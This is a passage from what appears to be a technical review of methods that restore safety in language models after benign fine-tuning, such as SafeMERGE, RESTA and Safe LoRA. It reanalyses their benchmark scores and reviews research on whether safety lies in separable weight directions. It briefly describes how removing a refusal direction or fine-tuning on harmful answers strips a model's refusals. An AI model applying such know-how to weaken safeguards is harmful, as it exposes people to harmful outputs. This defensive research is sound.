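The four aligned models were Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, plus the 7-billion-parameter instruct versions of Alibaba's Qwen-2 and Qwen-2.5. Djuhera and colleagues trained each one separately on GSM8K and PubMedQA, which gave eight fine-tuned models. They used rank-8 LoRA updates on the query and value matrices and a learning rate of 0.0001. The GSM8K runs made six passes through the data in batches of 32, and the PubMedQA runs made two in batches of 64. PubMedQA was by far the larger set. They say that 2,500 examples equal 1.2 per cent of it, which implies about 208,000 questions.

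The SafeMERGE paper compares its method with four others. SafeInstruct adds safety examples to the training data, RESTA adds a safety vector, Safe LoRA projects selected layers, and what the paper calls RESTA-Instruct merges the fine-tuned model with the aligned model. Only SafeInstruct changes the fine-tuning. The others edit the finished model, although RESTA also needs a second model trained on harmful data.

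The models answered the task questions without seeing any worked examples. They answered the harmful prompts from DirectHarm and HEx-PHI at temperature 1.0, which means they picked each token at random according to their unadjusted predicted probabilities. Llama Guard 3 then labelled each answer safe or unsafe.

### Llama-2 and Qwen-2

The table gives results for two of the models. All figures are percentages, and "harm" is the DirectHarm score.

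| Version | Llama-2, GSM8K | Harm | Llama-2, PubMedQA | Harm | Qwen-2, GSM8K | Harm | Qwen-2, PubMedQA | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 22.67 | 5.00 | 55.20 | 5.00 | 58.38 | 18.20 | 73.60 | 18.20 |
| Fine-tuned | 27.37 | 27.80 | 72.60 | 12.50 | 70.13 | 25.30 | 79.60 | 26.00 |
| SafeInstruct | 26.00 | 7.50 | 71.20 | 12.20 | 72.69 | 13.70 | 80.00 | 12.50 |
| RESTA | 24.94 | 7.50 | 57.10 | 5.80 | 60.73 | 18.80 | 75.80 | 18.50 |
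| Safe LoRA | 26.15 | 10.20 | 71.40 | 10.70 | 74.37 | 22.30 | 82.80 | 19.50 |
| SafeMERGE | 26.96 | 7.50 | 72.20 | 8.10 | 72.90 | 8.20 | 80.30 | 8.50 |

Llama-2 on PubMedQA shows the widest spread between methods. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 55.20 to 72.60 per cent, a gain of 17.40 points, and raised the DirectHarm score from 5.00 to 12.50, a rise of 7.50. SafeMERGE ended at 72.20 and 8.10. It therefore kept (72.20 − 55.20)/17.40 = 98 per cent of the gain and undid (12.50 − 8.10)/7.50 = 59 per cent of the safety loss. The same calculation for the other methods gives:

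| Defence | Gain kept | Safety loss undone |
|---|---|---|
| SafeInstruct | 92% | 4% |
| RESTA | 11% | 89% |
| Safe LoRA | 93% | 24% |
| SafeMERGE | 98% | 59% |

SafeMERGE was both more accurate and safer than SafeInstruct and Safe LoRA here. RESTA gave about nine fewer harmful answers in 400 than SafeMERGE, but got about 75 more questions wrong in 500. The two were almost level on HEx-PHI, at 4.20 and 4.30 per cent, so most users would not accept RESTA's loss of accuracy for so little extra safety.

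The table allows twelve comparisons between SafeMERGE and a rival. In nine of them, including all four with SafeInstruct, SafeMERGE is at least as good on both accuracy and DirectHarm and better on at least one. No rival does this against SafeMERGE in any of the twelve. Adding HEx-PHI reduces the nine to eight, because RESTA scored better on it with Llama-2 and GSM8K, at 4.30 per cent against 5.70. The two methods had equal DirectHarm scores in that comparison.

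Safe LoRA on Qwen-2 accounts for two of the remaining three cases. It scored 82.80 per cent on PubMedQA, compared with 80.30 for SafeMERGE, but it gave more than twice as many harmful answers on DirectHarm. Safe LoRA also beat the unrepaired model by 3.20 points, possibly because fine-tuning had gone somewhat too far and shrinking the update in some layers helped.

SafeMERGE was usually close to the best on both utility and harmfulness at once, but Safe LoRA was more accurate on Qwen-2, and RESTA was safer on Llama-2 after PubMedQA training. These scores don't fully support the claim by Djuhera and colleagues that SafeMERGE had the highest utility and the lowest harmfulness across all models and tasks.

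### Models that ended up safer than they began

SafeMERGE's results look better still for Llama-3.1 on GSM8K. The aligned model solved 73.80 per cent of the problems, and 11.30 per cent of its answers on DirectHarm were harmful. Fine-tuning raised the share of harmful answers to 28.30 per cent. After SafeMERGE, the model solved 78.50 per cent of the problems and gave 8.80 per cent harmful answers, a drop equal to 115 per cent of the rise caused by fine-tuning. SafeInstruct reached 77.40 per cent accuracy with 12.50 per cent harmful answers. The share of harmful answers was 11.90 per cent for RESTA, 13.50 per cent for RESTA-Instruct and 15.10 per cent for Safe LoRA.

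SafeMERGE also made both Qwen models less harmful than they were before fine-tuning, on both tasks. The safe adapter makes this possible. Llama-3.1 scored 6.30 per cent on DirectHarm with that adapter alone, so merging moved the fine-tuned model towards one that was safer than the aligned model. Safe LoRA, which has no such adapter, stayed above the aligned DirectHarm score in all eight cases. Llama-2 had less room to improve because it started at 5.00 per cent, and SafeMERGE left it at 7.50 and 8.10.

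The safety ratio is hard to interpret in these cases, and the plain scores are more informative. On Qwen-2 and GSM8K, SafeMERGE undid 241 per cent of the safety loss, mainly because the loss was only 7.10 points and the aligned model already scored poorly on safety. Harmful answers fell from 18.20 per cent in the aligned model to 8.20 per cent in the repaired one.

### How much safety data SafeInstruct needs

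Djuhera and colleagues trained SafeInstruct models with 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,500 safety examples and entered the safest version, always the one with 2,500, in the main comparison. The results for Llama-2, in per cent, were:

| Safety examples | GSM8K accuracy | DirectHarm | HEx-PHI | PubMedQA accuracy | DirectHarm | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.37 | 27.80 | 16.40 | 72.60 | 12.50 | 6.20 |
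| 100 | 23.42 | 10.20 | 10.50 | 69.40 | 26.00 | 10.90 |
| 500 | 23.80 | 10.00 | 7.90 | 69.70 | 18.80 | 10.50 |
| 1,000 | 25.17 | 7.90 | 6.80 | 71.20 | 15.20 | 6.90 |
| 2,500 | 26.00 | 7.50 | 6.20 | 71.20 | 12.20 | 6.30 |

In the PubMedQA results, adding 100 examples of safe answers more than doubled the DirectHarm score, from 12.50 to 26.00 per cent, and even 2,500 examples only brought it back to the undefended level. This is surprising, because safety examples should not make a model more harmful. More likely, the undefended run was unusually safe by chance. After the same training, the other three models scored between 20.20 and 26.00, closer to the score with 100 examples than to 12.50.

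If the fine-tuned model came from a lucky training run, the comparison on this task is unfair to SafeInstruct. SafeMERGE, RESTA and Safe LoRA all start from that finished model and would keep the benefit, while SafeInstruct requires a new training run that may not be as lucky. Several runs with different random seeds would show whether SafeInstruct undid 4 per cent of the safety loss because of the method or by chance.

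For the other three models, going from 100 to 2,500 examples lowered the DirectHarm score at every step. On Qwen-2 and GSM8K, for instance, it fell from 19.50 to 13.70. Accuracy ended slightly higher in all six combinations of these models and the two tasks. Across all four models, harmfulness was still falling at 2,500 examples on both tasks. Lyu and colleagues count 2,483 harmful queries in the same collection, so the largest setting used practically all of it.

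A user could get more from the collection by repeating it. In the PubMedQA runs, the model saw each safety example twice, while SafeMERGE's safe adapter saw each of its examples ten times. Some evidence suggests that SafeInstruct can do better. When Lyu and colleagues mixed this collection into GSM8K training for Llama-2, the model's rate of harmful answers on DirectHarm was 0.25 per cent, lower than the aligned model's 2.75 per cent. In Djuhera and colleagues' experiment on the same task, SafeInstruct's rate was 7.50 per cent, higher than the aligned model's 5.00 per cent. The two teams used different judges and counted harm differently, but these differences do not obviously explain why SafeInstruct was safer than the aligned model in one experiment and less safe in the other.

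### Telecommunications tasks

Djuhera and colleagues repeated the comparison on three sets of telecommunications questions, TeleData, TeleQnA and TSpecLLM. They trained on 80 per cent of each set, tested on the rest, and used another language model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, to compare the answers with the reference answers. The next table covers all twelve combinations of four models and three tasks. It adds up the accuracy gains before dividing, and averages the DirectHarm scores.

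| Version | Share of total gain kept | Mean DirectHarm |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 0% | 12.2% |
| Fine-tuned | 100% | 23.8% |
| SafeInstruct | 97% | 11.7% |
| RESTA | 18% | 13.6% |
| RESTA-Instruct | 62% | 13.6% |
| Safe LoRA | 90% | 14.6% |
| SafeMERGE | 99% | 9.5% |

SafeMERGE was the safest of the five defences on both DirectHarm and HEx-PHI in every case, and its accuracy never fell more than 0.7 points below the fine-tuned model's, even though its similarity thresholds came from the earlier tasks. SafeInstruct was close behind, and slightly more accurate in four of the twelve cases.

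The TSpecLLM results make SafeInstruct's effect harder to explain. There, Djuhera and colleagues mixed in just ten safety examples, and Qwen-2's DirectHarm score fell from 26.60 to 14.80 per cent, below the aligned model's 18.20. Ten examples have more influence in a small dataset than in a large one, but it is still hard to see why they helped so much here when 100 did not help Llama-2 on PubMedQA.

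### Which differences exceed sampling error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test set as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. For a score p on n questions marked right or wrong, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

If the results of models A and B are independent, the standard error of the difference between them is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), and a 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side. For Llama-2 on the 1,319 GSM8K questions, the standard errors are 1.22 points with SafeMERGE and 1.21 with Safe LoRA. The standard error of the difference is therefore 1.72 points, which gives a margin of ±3.4 points. The observed difference of 0.81 points is within that margin.

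The next table applies this to several comparisons, using 500 questions for PubMedQA and 400 prompts for DirectHarm. Each difference is SafeMERGE's score minus the other score, in percentage points.

| Measure | Model and task | Compared with | Difference | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Llama-2, GSM8K | Safe LoRA | +0.81 | ±3.4 |
| Accuracy | Llama-2, GSM8K | RESTA | +2.02 | ±3.3 |
| Accuracy | Llama-2, PubMedQA | Safe LoRA | +0.80 | ±5.6 |
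| Accuracy | Llama-2, PubMedQA | RESTA | +15.10 | ±5.9 |
| Accuracy | Qwen-2, GSM8K | RESTA | +12.17 | ±3.6 |
| Accuracy | Qwen-2, PubMedQA | Safe LoRA | −2.50 | ±4.8 |
| DirectHarm | Llama-2, PubMedQA | Safe LoRA | −2.60 | ±4.0 |
| DirectHarm | Qwen-2, GSM8K | SafeInstruct | −5.50 | ±4.3 |
| DirectHarm | Qwen-2, PubMedQA | Safe LoRA | −11.00 | ±4.7 |
| DirectHarm | Llama-3.1, GSM8K | Aligned model | −2.50 | ±4.2 |
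| DirectHarm | Qwen-2, GSM8K | Aligned model | −10.00 | ±4.6 |

By this standard, RESTA's large accuracy losses are real, and so is SafeMERGE's safety lead over Safe LoRA on Qwen-2. SafeMERGE is sometimes more accurate than Safe LoRA and sometimes less, but all the differences are within the margin. Llama-3.1's harmfulness falls below the aligned model's by ten answers, which could be chance, but Qwen-2's drop is too large to be chance.

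These margins are too wide if two models tend to fail on the same questions, which is likely when both are repairs of one fine-tuned model. Miller recommends comparing the models question by question. If their results have a correlation of r and similar standard errors, the margin is multiplied by √(1 − r), which reduces it to 71 per cent of its width at r = 0.5 and 45 per cent at r = 0.8. At 0.8, RESTA's 2.02-point deficit on GSM8K would fall outside the margin. The 0.81-point gap between SafeMERGE and Safe LoRA would do so only at a correlation above 0.94. Publishing the result for each question would let readers calculate these margins properly.

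SafeMERGE was more accurate than SafeInstruct in all eight combinations of model and task, by an average of 0.6 points, and its mean DirectHarm score was 8.9 per cent compared with 12.0. Any one of these accuracy leads would be weak evidence, but leads in all eight cases suggest a real difference. However, the cases are not independent, because they share two sets of questions and one set of harmful prompts. Careful tuning of SafeMERGE could also have produced a small lead in every case.

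The formula leaves out other sources of noise, such as the random seed used in training. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained five copies of each model that differed only in their seed. In the most extreme case, copies of a small Llama model complied with between 73 and 82 per cent of harmful requests. Seeds mattered less in the runs most similar to SafeMERGE's, in which Lyu and colleagues trained Llama-2 on GSM8K with three seeds and a plain chat template. The standard deviations were 0.41 points for accuracy and 0.82 for DirectHarm. Djuhera and colleagues report neither seeds nor error bars.

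Sampling at temperature 1.0 also makes single answers less stable. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that models switched between refusing and complying at an average rate of 19.4 per cent at this temperature, compared with 7.8 per cent at temperature 0. The standard error above already includes this randomness, but the randomness also limits how strongly two models' results can correlate, and therefore how much a paired comparison can help.

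Even careful error bars may be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Messing, who found that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60 per cent too small. Correcting for this would multiply them by 1.7 to 2.5. A margin of ±4.3 points would become at least ±7, and SafeMERGE's safety lead over SafeInstruct on Qwen-2 would no longer be clear.

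Some of the published scores also do not correspond to a whole number of answers. SafeMERGE's 26.96 per cent on GSM8K would be 355.6 correct answers out of 1,319, and its 8.10 per cent on DirectHarm would be 32.4 harmful answers out of 400. Averaging over several runs could produce such figures. If so, reporting the spread between runs would have removed much of the uncertainty here.

### Settings chosen on the test prompts

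Djuhera and colleagues chose the threshold τ and the weight α on the same benchmarks they used to report results. They also picked each safe adapter by its score on the same harmful prompts. Picking the best of many noisy results makes the winner look better than it is. If 20 combinations of settings were equally good, with independent errors and a standard error of 1.36 points, the lowest DirectHarm score would be 2.5 points too low on average. For the best of four, the number of SafeInstruct versions, it would be 1.4 points too low. In practice, the models being compared are tested on the same prompts and so share some of their errors. This makes the bias smaller, but it still favours the method with more settings to tune.

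Their held-out check on Llama-3.1 and GSM8K is somewhat reassuring, but they do not give its scores. They reply that DirectHarm and HEx-PHI have no separate prompts for tuning. This is a valid defense for the safety results but a weaker one for accuracy, because GSM8K has thousands of training problems, and some could be set aside for tuning. They recommend that future benchmarks include a validation set.

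The team also used different rules to choose which version of each method to compare. For SafeInstruct they took the safest version, and for SafeMERGE the one with the best balance of safety and accuracy. For RESTA they used a strength of 0.5, the highest they tried. Their plots for Qwen-2 show that RESTA's plain linear version kept accuracy close to the fine-tuned model's but left the model much more harmful, while the version with DARE was safer and less accurate. The 11 per cent of the gain that RESTA kept on Llama-2 and PubMedQA therefore applies to one setting, and a comparison at equal harmfulness would be more informative.

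### RESTA and plain merging as tested here

RESTA's original training data were unavailable, so Djuhera and colleagues built new safety vectors from two other collections of harmful questions, AdvBench and HarmfulQA. Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 38.30 per cent of DirectHarm prompts after training on AdvBench and 94.00 per cent after training on HarmfulQA, so the two vectors must differ considerably.

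The rebuilt RESTA also performed worse than the original. Bhardwaj and colleagues had repaired a LoRA-tuned Llama-2 on GSM8K with no loss of accuracy, whereas the rebuilt version kept 48 per cent of the accuracy gain on the same model and task, at the same strength of 0.5. Djuhera and colleagues conclude that subtracting harmful task vectors is less effective, at least for the tasks they studied. The contrast with the original results suggests that at least part of the problem lies in the particular vectors used in the rebuilt version.

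The test of plain merging is harder to interpret. For RESTA-Instruct, Djuhera and colleagues give the formula

θ_merged = θ_F + αθ_A, with α = 0.5,

where θ_F is the fine-tuned model and θ_A the aligned one. They credit the idea to Farn and colleagues, whose formula is a true weighted average with weights that sum to 1. Here the weights sum to 1.5. If fine-tuning changed the aligned weights by Δ, so that θ_F = θ_A + Δ, the result is 1.5θ_A + Δ, which makes every aligned weight half as large again. A network altered that much would be unlikely to work, yet the RESTA-Instruct models answered many questions correctly, so the code probably did something else.

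It may have divided the result by 1.5. That would give θ_A + 0.67Δ, the same as an ordinary merge that gives the fine-tuned model two thirds of the weight. Under the quadratic approximation, such a merge keeps 89 per cent of the improvement in task loss, but RESTA-Instruct kept only 62 per cent of the accuracy gain on the telecommunications tasks. Accuracy need not follow loss closely, but the gap is a reason to doubt that the result was divided by 1.5. Alternatively, θ_A in the formula may mean the difference between the aligned and base models, which would make the method a half-strength version of MergeAlign.

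Farn and colleagues tuned the merging weight for each model and task and often lost no accuracy. Djuhera and colleagues used one fixed weight and concluded that merging with the instruct model erases what the model learned in fine-tuning. They also object that some instruct models are not safe enough to merge with, which is true whatever merging formula is used. But their results are poor evidence that a well-tuned plain merge loses more accuracy than SafeMERGE.

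### What the safety scores leave out

Djuhera and colleagues did not test for needless refusals. This matters most when a model's harmfulness falls well below the aligned model's, because the model has become more cautious than it was before fine-tuning, and some of that caution may extend to harmless questions. Qwen-2 is the obvious model to check, since its DirectHarm score fell by more than half.

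The tests of general ability cannot fill this gap. MMLU is also uninformative for Llama-2, because the model's scores are near the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. A repair that damaged its knowledge could hardly have lowered them further.

In response to criticism of their choice of judge, Djuhera and colleagues added a second one, ShieldGemma. It gave a lower score than Llama Guard in all 112 comparisons on the two main tasks. The difference was never more than 1.3 points and the methods kept nearly the same order, so the results do not depend on the quirks of one judge.

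Two judges can still share a weakness. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins et al., 2026) reports that models trained on multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions began answering harmful prompts with a single character or word, and that Llama Guard 3 marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. PubMedQA asks for yes, no or maybe. If the training answers were equally short, part of the rise in harmfulness after PubMedQA training may have been a loss of coherence, and a repair that restored full sentences would have been scored as improving safety. Measuring perplexity, as the paper recommends, would help distinguish incoherent answers from harmful ones.

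The choice of prompts can also change the conclusion. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B trained on GSM8K was safer than the aligned model on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another. Using both DirectHarm and HEx-PHI somewhat reduces this risk, although both consist of direct requests.

Djuhera and colleagues say they left out jailbreaks because they were studying the safety a model loses through harmless training, and because testing jailbreaks requires separate attack tools and closer checking of the answers. That is a reasonable limit for a first test, but the direct requests they did test are also the kind the safe adapter was trained on. Lyu and colleagues found that most queries in the safety collection, like those in DirectHarm, are single sentences asking outright for help with something harmful. When they used this data to protect a model, the protection worked far less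 well on harmful requests disguised as maths problems. SafeMERGE's scores on DirectHarm may therefore overstate its protection against requests in other forms.

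## 2025: Can safety and task skill be separated in the weights?

Safety vectors, projections and layer selection all rely on the assumption that safety occupies particular directions or places in the weights, which a task update can avoid. If this is true, better engineering can remove the trade-off between accuracy and safety. If the task depends on the same directions, every repair sacrifices some accuracy or safety. Researchers have published evidence for both views, but they measured different things.

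### A model with two weights

Suppose a model has only two weights, and a and b are their changes from the aligned values. Safety depends only on a, with a loss of ½a². How much a repair harms task performance then depends on the task loss.

If the task loss is ½(b − 1)², it depends only on b, so a repair can set a back to 0 without raising the loss. But if the task loss is ½(a − 1)², lowering it requires the same change in a that harms safety, so restoring safety removes the skill.

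A task loss of ½(a + b − 1)² lies between these extremes. Gradient descent from the aligned model changes both weights equally and stops at a = b = 0.5. Setting a back to 0 raises the task loss from 0 to 0.125, a quarter of its original value of 0.5. Both the safety loss and the task loss are zero at a = 0, b = 1. Training could reach that point by keeping a at 0, but a repair that only deletes changes cannot, because it cannot raise b to 1. Repairing a model after training can therefore reduce accuracy even when a fully accurate and safe model exists.

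### Evidence for separation

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025), the main study against separation, summarises two findings from 2024 that support separation. One of these comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues identified a direction in a model's activations that controls refusal. Removing this direction stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

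If r is that direction, scaled to length 1, removing it from an activation h gives h − (r·h)r. Replacing a layer's weights W with (I − rrᵀ)W has the same effect on the layer's output, so removing a single direction from the activations corresponds to a rank-one edit of each weight matrix. This edit turns refusal off, but it does not show which weight changes weakened refusal during fine-tuning, or whether the task depends on them.

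Wei, Huang and colleagues looked for safety in the weights. According to Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, they found that altering a specific 3 per cent of the weights destroyed safety, while altering a random 3 per cent had a negligible effect. However, Ponkshe and colleagues note that freezing the critical regions during fine-tuning did not preserve safety. Copying the aligned values back into those regions afterwards may also fail because, like freezing, it leaves every other weight changed. Gu, Wang and Mao, in *Improve Safety Training of Large Language Models with Safety-Critical Singular Vectors Localization*, go further and claim to find directions in the weights that contribute only to safety.

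Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, tested whether safety training has to damage other skills. They trained three instruct models on 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe responses, once by updating all the weights and once with LoRA. The table shows the percentage of jailbreak prompts from the WildJailbreak set that succeeded and the percentage of 500 mathematics problems answered correctly.

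| Model | Attacks: before | Attacks: full | Attacks: LoRA | Maths: before | Maths: full | Maths: LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.05 | 0.05 | 7.80 | 71.2 | 60.4 | 70.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.30 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 45.8 | 32.6 | 45.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 56.70 | 0.00 | 7.15 | 10.0 | 0.4 | 12.6 |

LoRA made the models much safer and only slightly reduced their mathematics performance, although Mistral lost 3.5 points on the MMLU knowledge test. Full training did far more damage, and many of the resulting models refused harmless requests.

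Mou and colleagues explain the difference geometrically. They used singular value decomposition to find the eight strongest input directions of each original weight matrix and of its safety update, then took the largest cosine between the two sets. This cosine was typically below 0.1 with LoRA and generally above 0.4 with full training. An update does not change a layer's response to an input that is perpendicular to all of the update's input directions.

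The low LoRA figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Cosines between random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or 0.016. Llama-3.1-8B's 224 attention and feed-forward matrices give about 14,000 cosines, and the largest of 14,000 random cosines would be around 0.06. The LoRA figure is therefore close to what chance would produce. The comparison also covers only eight of the thousands of directions in each matrix, and the task may depend on the others.

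Mou and colleagues also made a more direct measurement, of how much training changed the model's internal activations. LoRA safety training changed them less than full training did on harmless requests, but more on jailbreak prompts. A good repair needs this selectivity. However, Mou and colleagues added safety to general instruct models, not to models already fine-tuned for a task. They also trained separate LoRA updates on finance and code, which overlapped more with the original weights than the safety update did and reduced general skill more. They do not report how much the safety update overlaps with those task updates.

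In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the gradients of safety training and task training. They found that safety gradients occupy only a few directions, while task gradients spread over many. The two often point against each other, but the conflict is confined to those few directions. If safety used 20 of 4,000 directions and a task gradient were spread evenly, removing those 20 would delete only 0.5 per cent of the task gradient's squared length, though a gradient that conflicts with safety may lose more.

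Their method removes the conflicting part at each training step, and they report nearly full safety with no loss on the task. In the two-weight example, this is like keeping weight a fixed while training b. The result is evidence that solutions with both safety and task skill exist, but it doesn't show that deleting part of a finished update will find one.

*Safety at One Shot* (2026) applies the same idea after fine-tuning. Its central experiment trains the damaged model for a few more epochs on a single refusal example, whose gradient covers nearly the same directions as that of a whole batch. The paper reports full recovery of safety without loss of utility. This suggests that a repair may need to move the weights in only a few directions, but it doesn't show whether the task also depends on those directions.

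### Ponkshe and colleagues' tests

Ponkshe and colleagues tested the assumption behind projection on five models: Llama-3.2 1B, Llama-2 7B, and Qwen-2.5 1.5B, 3B and 7B. They ranked the directions of the alignment matrix that Safe LoRA also uses by strength. Selecting the strongest fraction gave them a true projector P, without the full-rank problem in Safe LoRA's formula.

They then fully fine-tuned each aligned model on 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful answers. From each update Δ, they kept either PΔ, the part inside the alignment directions, or the remainder, (I − P)Δ. They measured utility on GSM8K and used GPT-4o-mini to grade answers to harmful prompts from 1 to 5. As a control, they repeated the tests with random directions.

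The share of the harmful update's squared length inside P grew in line with the number of directions, as it did for the mathematics update and for random directions. The harmful update was therefore not concentrated in the alignment directions, although it should have been if they were specific to safety.

Behaviour did depend on the choice of directions. The next table gives the average results for the five aligned models when only a quarter of the directions remained. The percentages are shares of the change that the full update caused.

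| Directions kept | Maths gain remaining | Rise in harm remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest alignment directions | 29% | 37% |
| Random directions | 20% | 13% |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the alignment directions are generally influential and amplify useful and harmful learning alike. In the averages, however, the alignment directions preserved about 1.4 times as much mathematical skill as random directions but almost three times as much harm, so they may matter more for safety without being exclusive to it. This comparison is only suggestive, because accuracy and harm are graded on different scales, the accuracies are rounded to whole points, and Qwen-2.5 7B had gained only seven points.

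The more realistic test used a training set of 80 per cent mathematics and 20 per cent harmful answers. Removing alignment directions lowered accuracy faster than removing random ones, while harmfulness fell at a similar rate. With half of the directions kept, the alignment directions preserved about 40 per cent of the accuracy gain and undid about 60 per cent of the rise in harm, averaged over the five models. Random directions preserved about a third of the gain and undid about 70 per cent of the rise. Neither choice was better on both measures, so careful selection had little advantage over reducing the update arbitrarily.

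To look for safety directions outside the alignment matrix, Ponkshe and colleagues measured how much the main directions of different updates overlap. If Q₁ and Q₂ contain perpendicular unit vectors for two sets of k₁ and k₂ directions, the overlap is

‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖_F² / min(k₁, k₂).

The score is 0 when the two sets are perpendicular and 1 when one contains the other. If two sets of 10 directions in a 1,000-dimensional space share 2 directions and the rest are perpendicular, they score 2/10 = 0.2. Two random sets of the same size would score 10/1000 = 0.01 on average.

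The harmful update overlapped most with the mathematics update, although one would expect it to overlap most with the alignment update, since those two push safety in opposite directions. The pattern held in every layer of every model, and also for a small Llama model that the team had aligned with a different method. In a separate test on Qwen-2.5 1.5B, the team projected one layer at a time. None of the ten layers they tried separated safety from learning, which directly challenges methods that select layers.

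A second version of the experiments is less convincing. Ponkshe and colleagues trained the base models on safe answers only, to isolate safety from general helpfulness. For Llama-2 7B, this lowered the harm grade only from 4.27 to 3.54, while the ordinary chat model scored 1.74. Because the update added so little safety, it is weak evidence about where safety is located.

Ponkshe and colleagues also found that harmful and useful prompts activate overlapping sets of directions. This may be compatible with both the single refusal direction and Cao and colleagues' probes, which could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones after fine-tuning. If two sets of 100 directions share 99, their overlap is 0.99, and the remaining direction may be all that a probe needs. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that a single direction can control refusal in a given model, but they reject the stronger claim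 that safety has its own stable subspace that a defence can edit without affecting anything else.

### A formal result and its limits

In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) derive limits on how much safety and task skill a model can lose. They measure each loss as a gap, which is how far the model's average negative log-probability for the wanted answers exceeds an ideal model's.

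Their first setting adds safety examples to the training data, with a weight λ on the safety loss. The task gap is then at most

λ Σ D(x) KL(μ_safe(x) ‖ μ_task(x)),

where the sum covers only prompts x that occur in both the safety data and the task data. D(x) is the frequency of the prompt in the safety data, and the KL divergence measures how much the two sets of wanted answers differ. If a tenth of the safety prompts also occur in the task data, with a divergence of 2, and λ is 0.5, the task gap is at most 0.5 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.1.

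School mathematics problems and direct harmful requests share almost no prompts, so the limit for them is zero. Despite the paper's title, this theorem predicts no necessary trade-off in the case that most repair studies test. This is because the proof assumes that some set of weights gives ideal answers to both kinds of prompt, and compares the trained model with a model that has those weights. It also assumes that training finds the best solution and that log-probabilities are bounded.

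The second setting uses no safety data but keeps the weights within a distance ε of the aligned model. If L is the fastest rate at which the safety loss can rise in that region, the safety gap grows by at most Lε. The proof uses only the distance, so this limit also applies to merging. Halving a task update halves the limit.

The matching result for task skill needs a correction. Let g be the task gradient at the aligned model and M an upper limit on the curvature of the task loss. The published theorem gives an improvement in task loss of at least ‖g‖²/(2M) for any ε, but a model that cannot move cannot improve. The proof works only if ε is at least ‖g‖/M. For smaller distances, the same reasoning guarantees an improvement of

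ε‖g‖ − ½Mε².

With ‖g‖ = 2 and M = 4, a distance of 0.5 guarantees an improvement of 0.5, while a distance of 0.1 guarantees only 0.18. A tighter constraint therefore lowers both the possible safety loss and the guaranteed gain. However, the guarantee applies to the best model within the distance, and a merged model may not be the best one.

All these bounds limit how bad the outcome can be. None proves a minimum degradation, so they do not establish that a trade-off is unavoidable. In the experiments, Chen and colleagues aligned Llama-2-7B on Orca, a general instruction dataset. They measured safety by the loss on Orca and did not test whether the model refused harmful requests.

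Springer and colleagues do prove a minimum safety loss, under stronger assumptions. They suppose that safety is very sensitive to a few directions and that the task gradient initially avoids them. After a short training time t, the weights have moved by approximately

−tg + ½t²Hg,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the task loss. The first term avoids the safety directions, but Hg can point into them. The movement along those directions then grows as t², and the safety loss, which is quadratic in the movement, grows as t⁴. Doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16.

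This could explain how harmless training breaks safety even when it starts in a harmless direction. However, the result covers only early training, and it was impractical for Springer and colleagues to calculate whether Hg points towards the safety directions. Their simpler measure of overlap mostly distinguished safe from damaging datasets after full fine-tuning, but had no clear relationship with harm after LoRA. It is also uncertain whether alignment is a sharp structure, since Guo and colleagues found that alignment flattened the safety loss, and that harmless fine-tuning then concentrated sharpness in the late feed-forward layers.

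Under Springer and colleagues' theory, the damage may lie in only a few directions, which would make it easy to remove. But gradient descent moved the weights along those directions because doing so lowered the task loss, so reversing the movement may reduce accuracy.

### What the results predict for repairs

The results of Mou and colleagues and Ponkshe and colleagues do not directly contradict each other, because the two teams compared different things. Mou and colleagues compared LoRA safety updates with a model's original weights, while Ponkshe and colleagues compared full updates from alignment, mathematics and harmful training.

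The two studies also differ in that Mou and colleagues compared input directions of the weight matrices, while Ponkshe and colleagues' formulas compare output directions. Suppose a safety update is uvᵀ and a task update is uzᵀ, where v and z are perpendicular. Both change the layer's output along u, so their output directions overlap completely. But the safety update acts only on the part of the input along v, and the task update only on the part along z. Two updates can therefore overlap heavily in their output directions and still hardly interfere.

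Safe LoRA's filter also works on the output side, so Ponkshe and colleagues' results apply to it most directly. Based on those results, at equal harmfulness, projection should keep no more accuracy than shrinking the whole update. Tests by Vishnubhotla and colleagues provide some support for this. Safe LoRA made two Llama models safer but less accurate on all four datasets, and made a Qwen model trained on science questions less safe and less accurate.

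Ponkshe and colleagues did not add a safety vector or a safe adapter, so their results are weaker evidence against RESTA and SafeMERGE. Mou and colleagues' results are more encouraging for these methods, because a LoRA update trained only on safe answers did little harm to general skill. The same may not hold for a model that has since learned a task. SafeMERGE also shrinks part of the task update, which can reduce accuracy even if the safe adapter does not.

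Peng and colleagues split the change in a layer's output into one part from the layer's own weights and another from changes in its input. A selective repair that restores the layer's aligned weights removes only the first part, because the layer still receives altered activations from earlier layers that were not repaired. Seth and colleagues call the low-rank account of safety contested, and say that the more targeted an edit is, the more it depends on locating safety correctly.

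## 2025–2026: Choosing or learning the size of the correction

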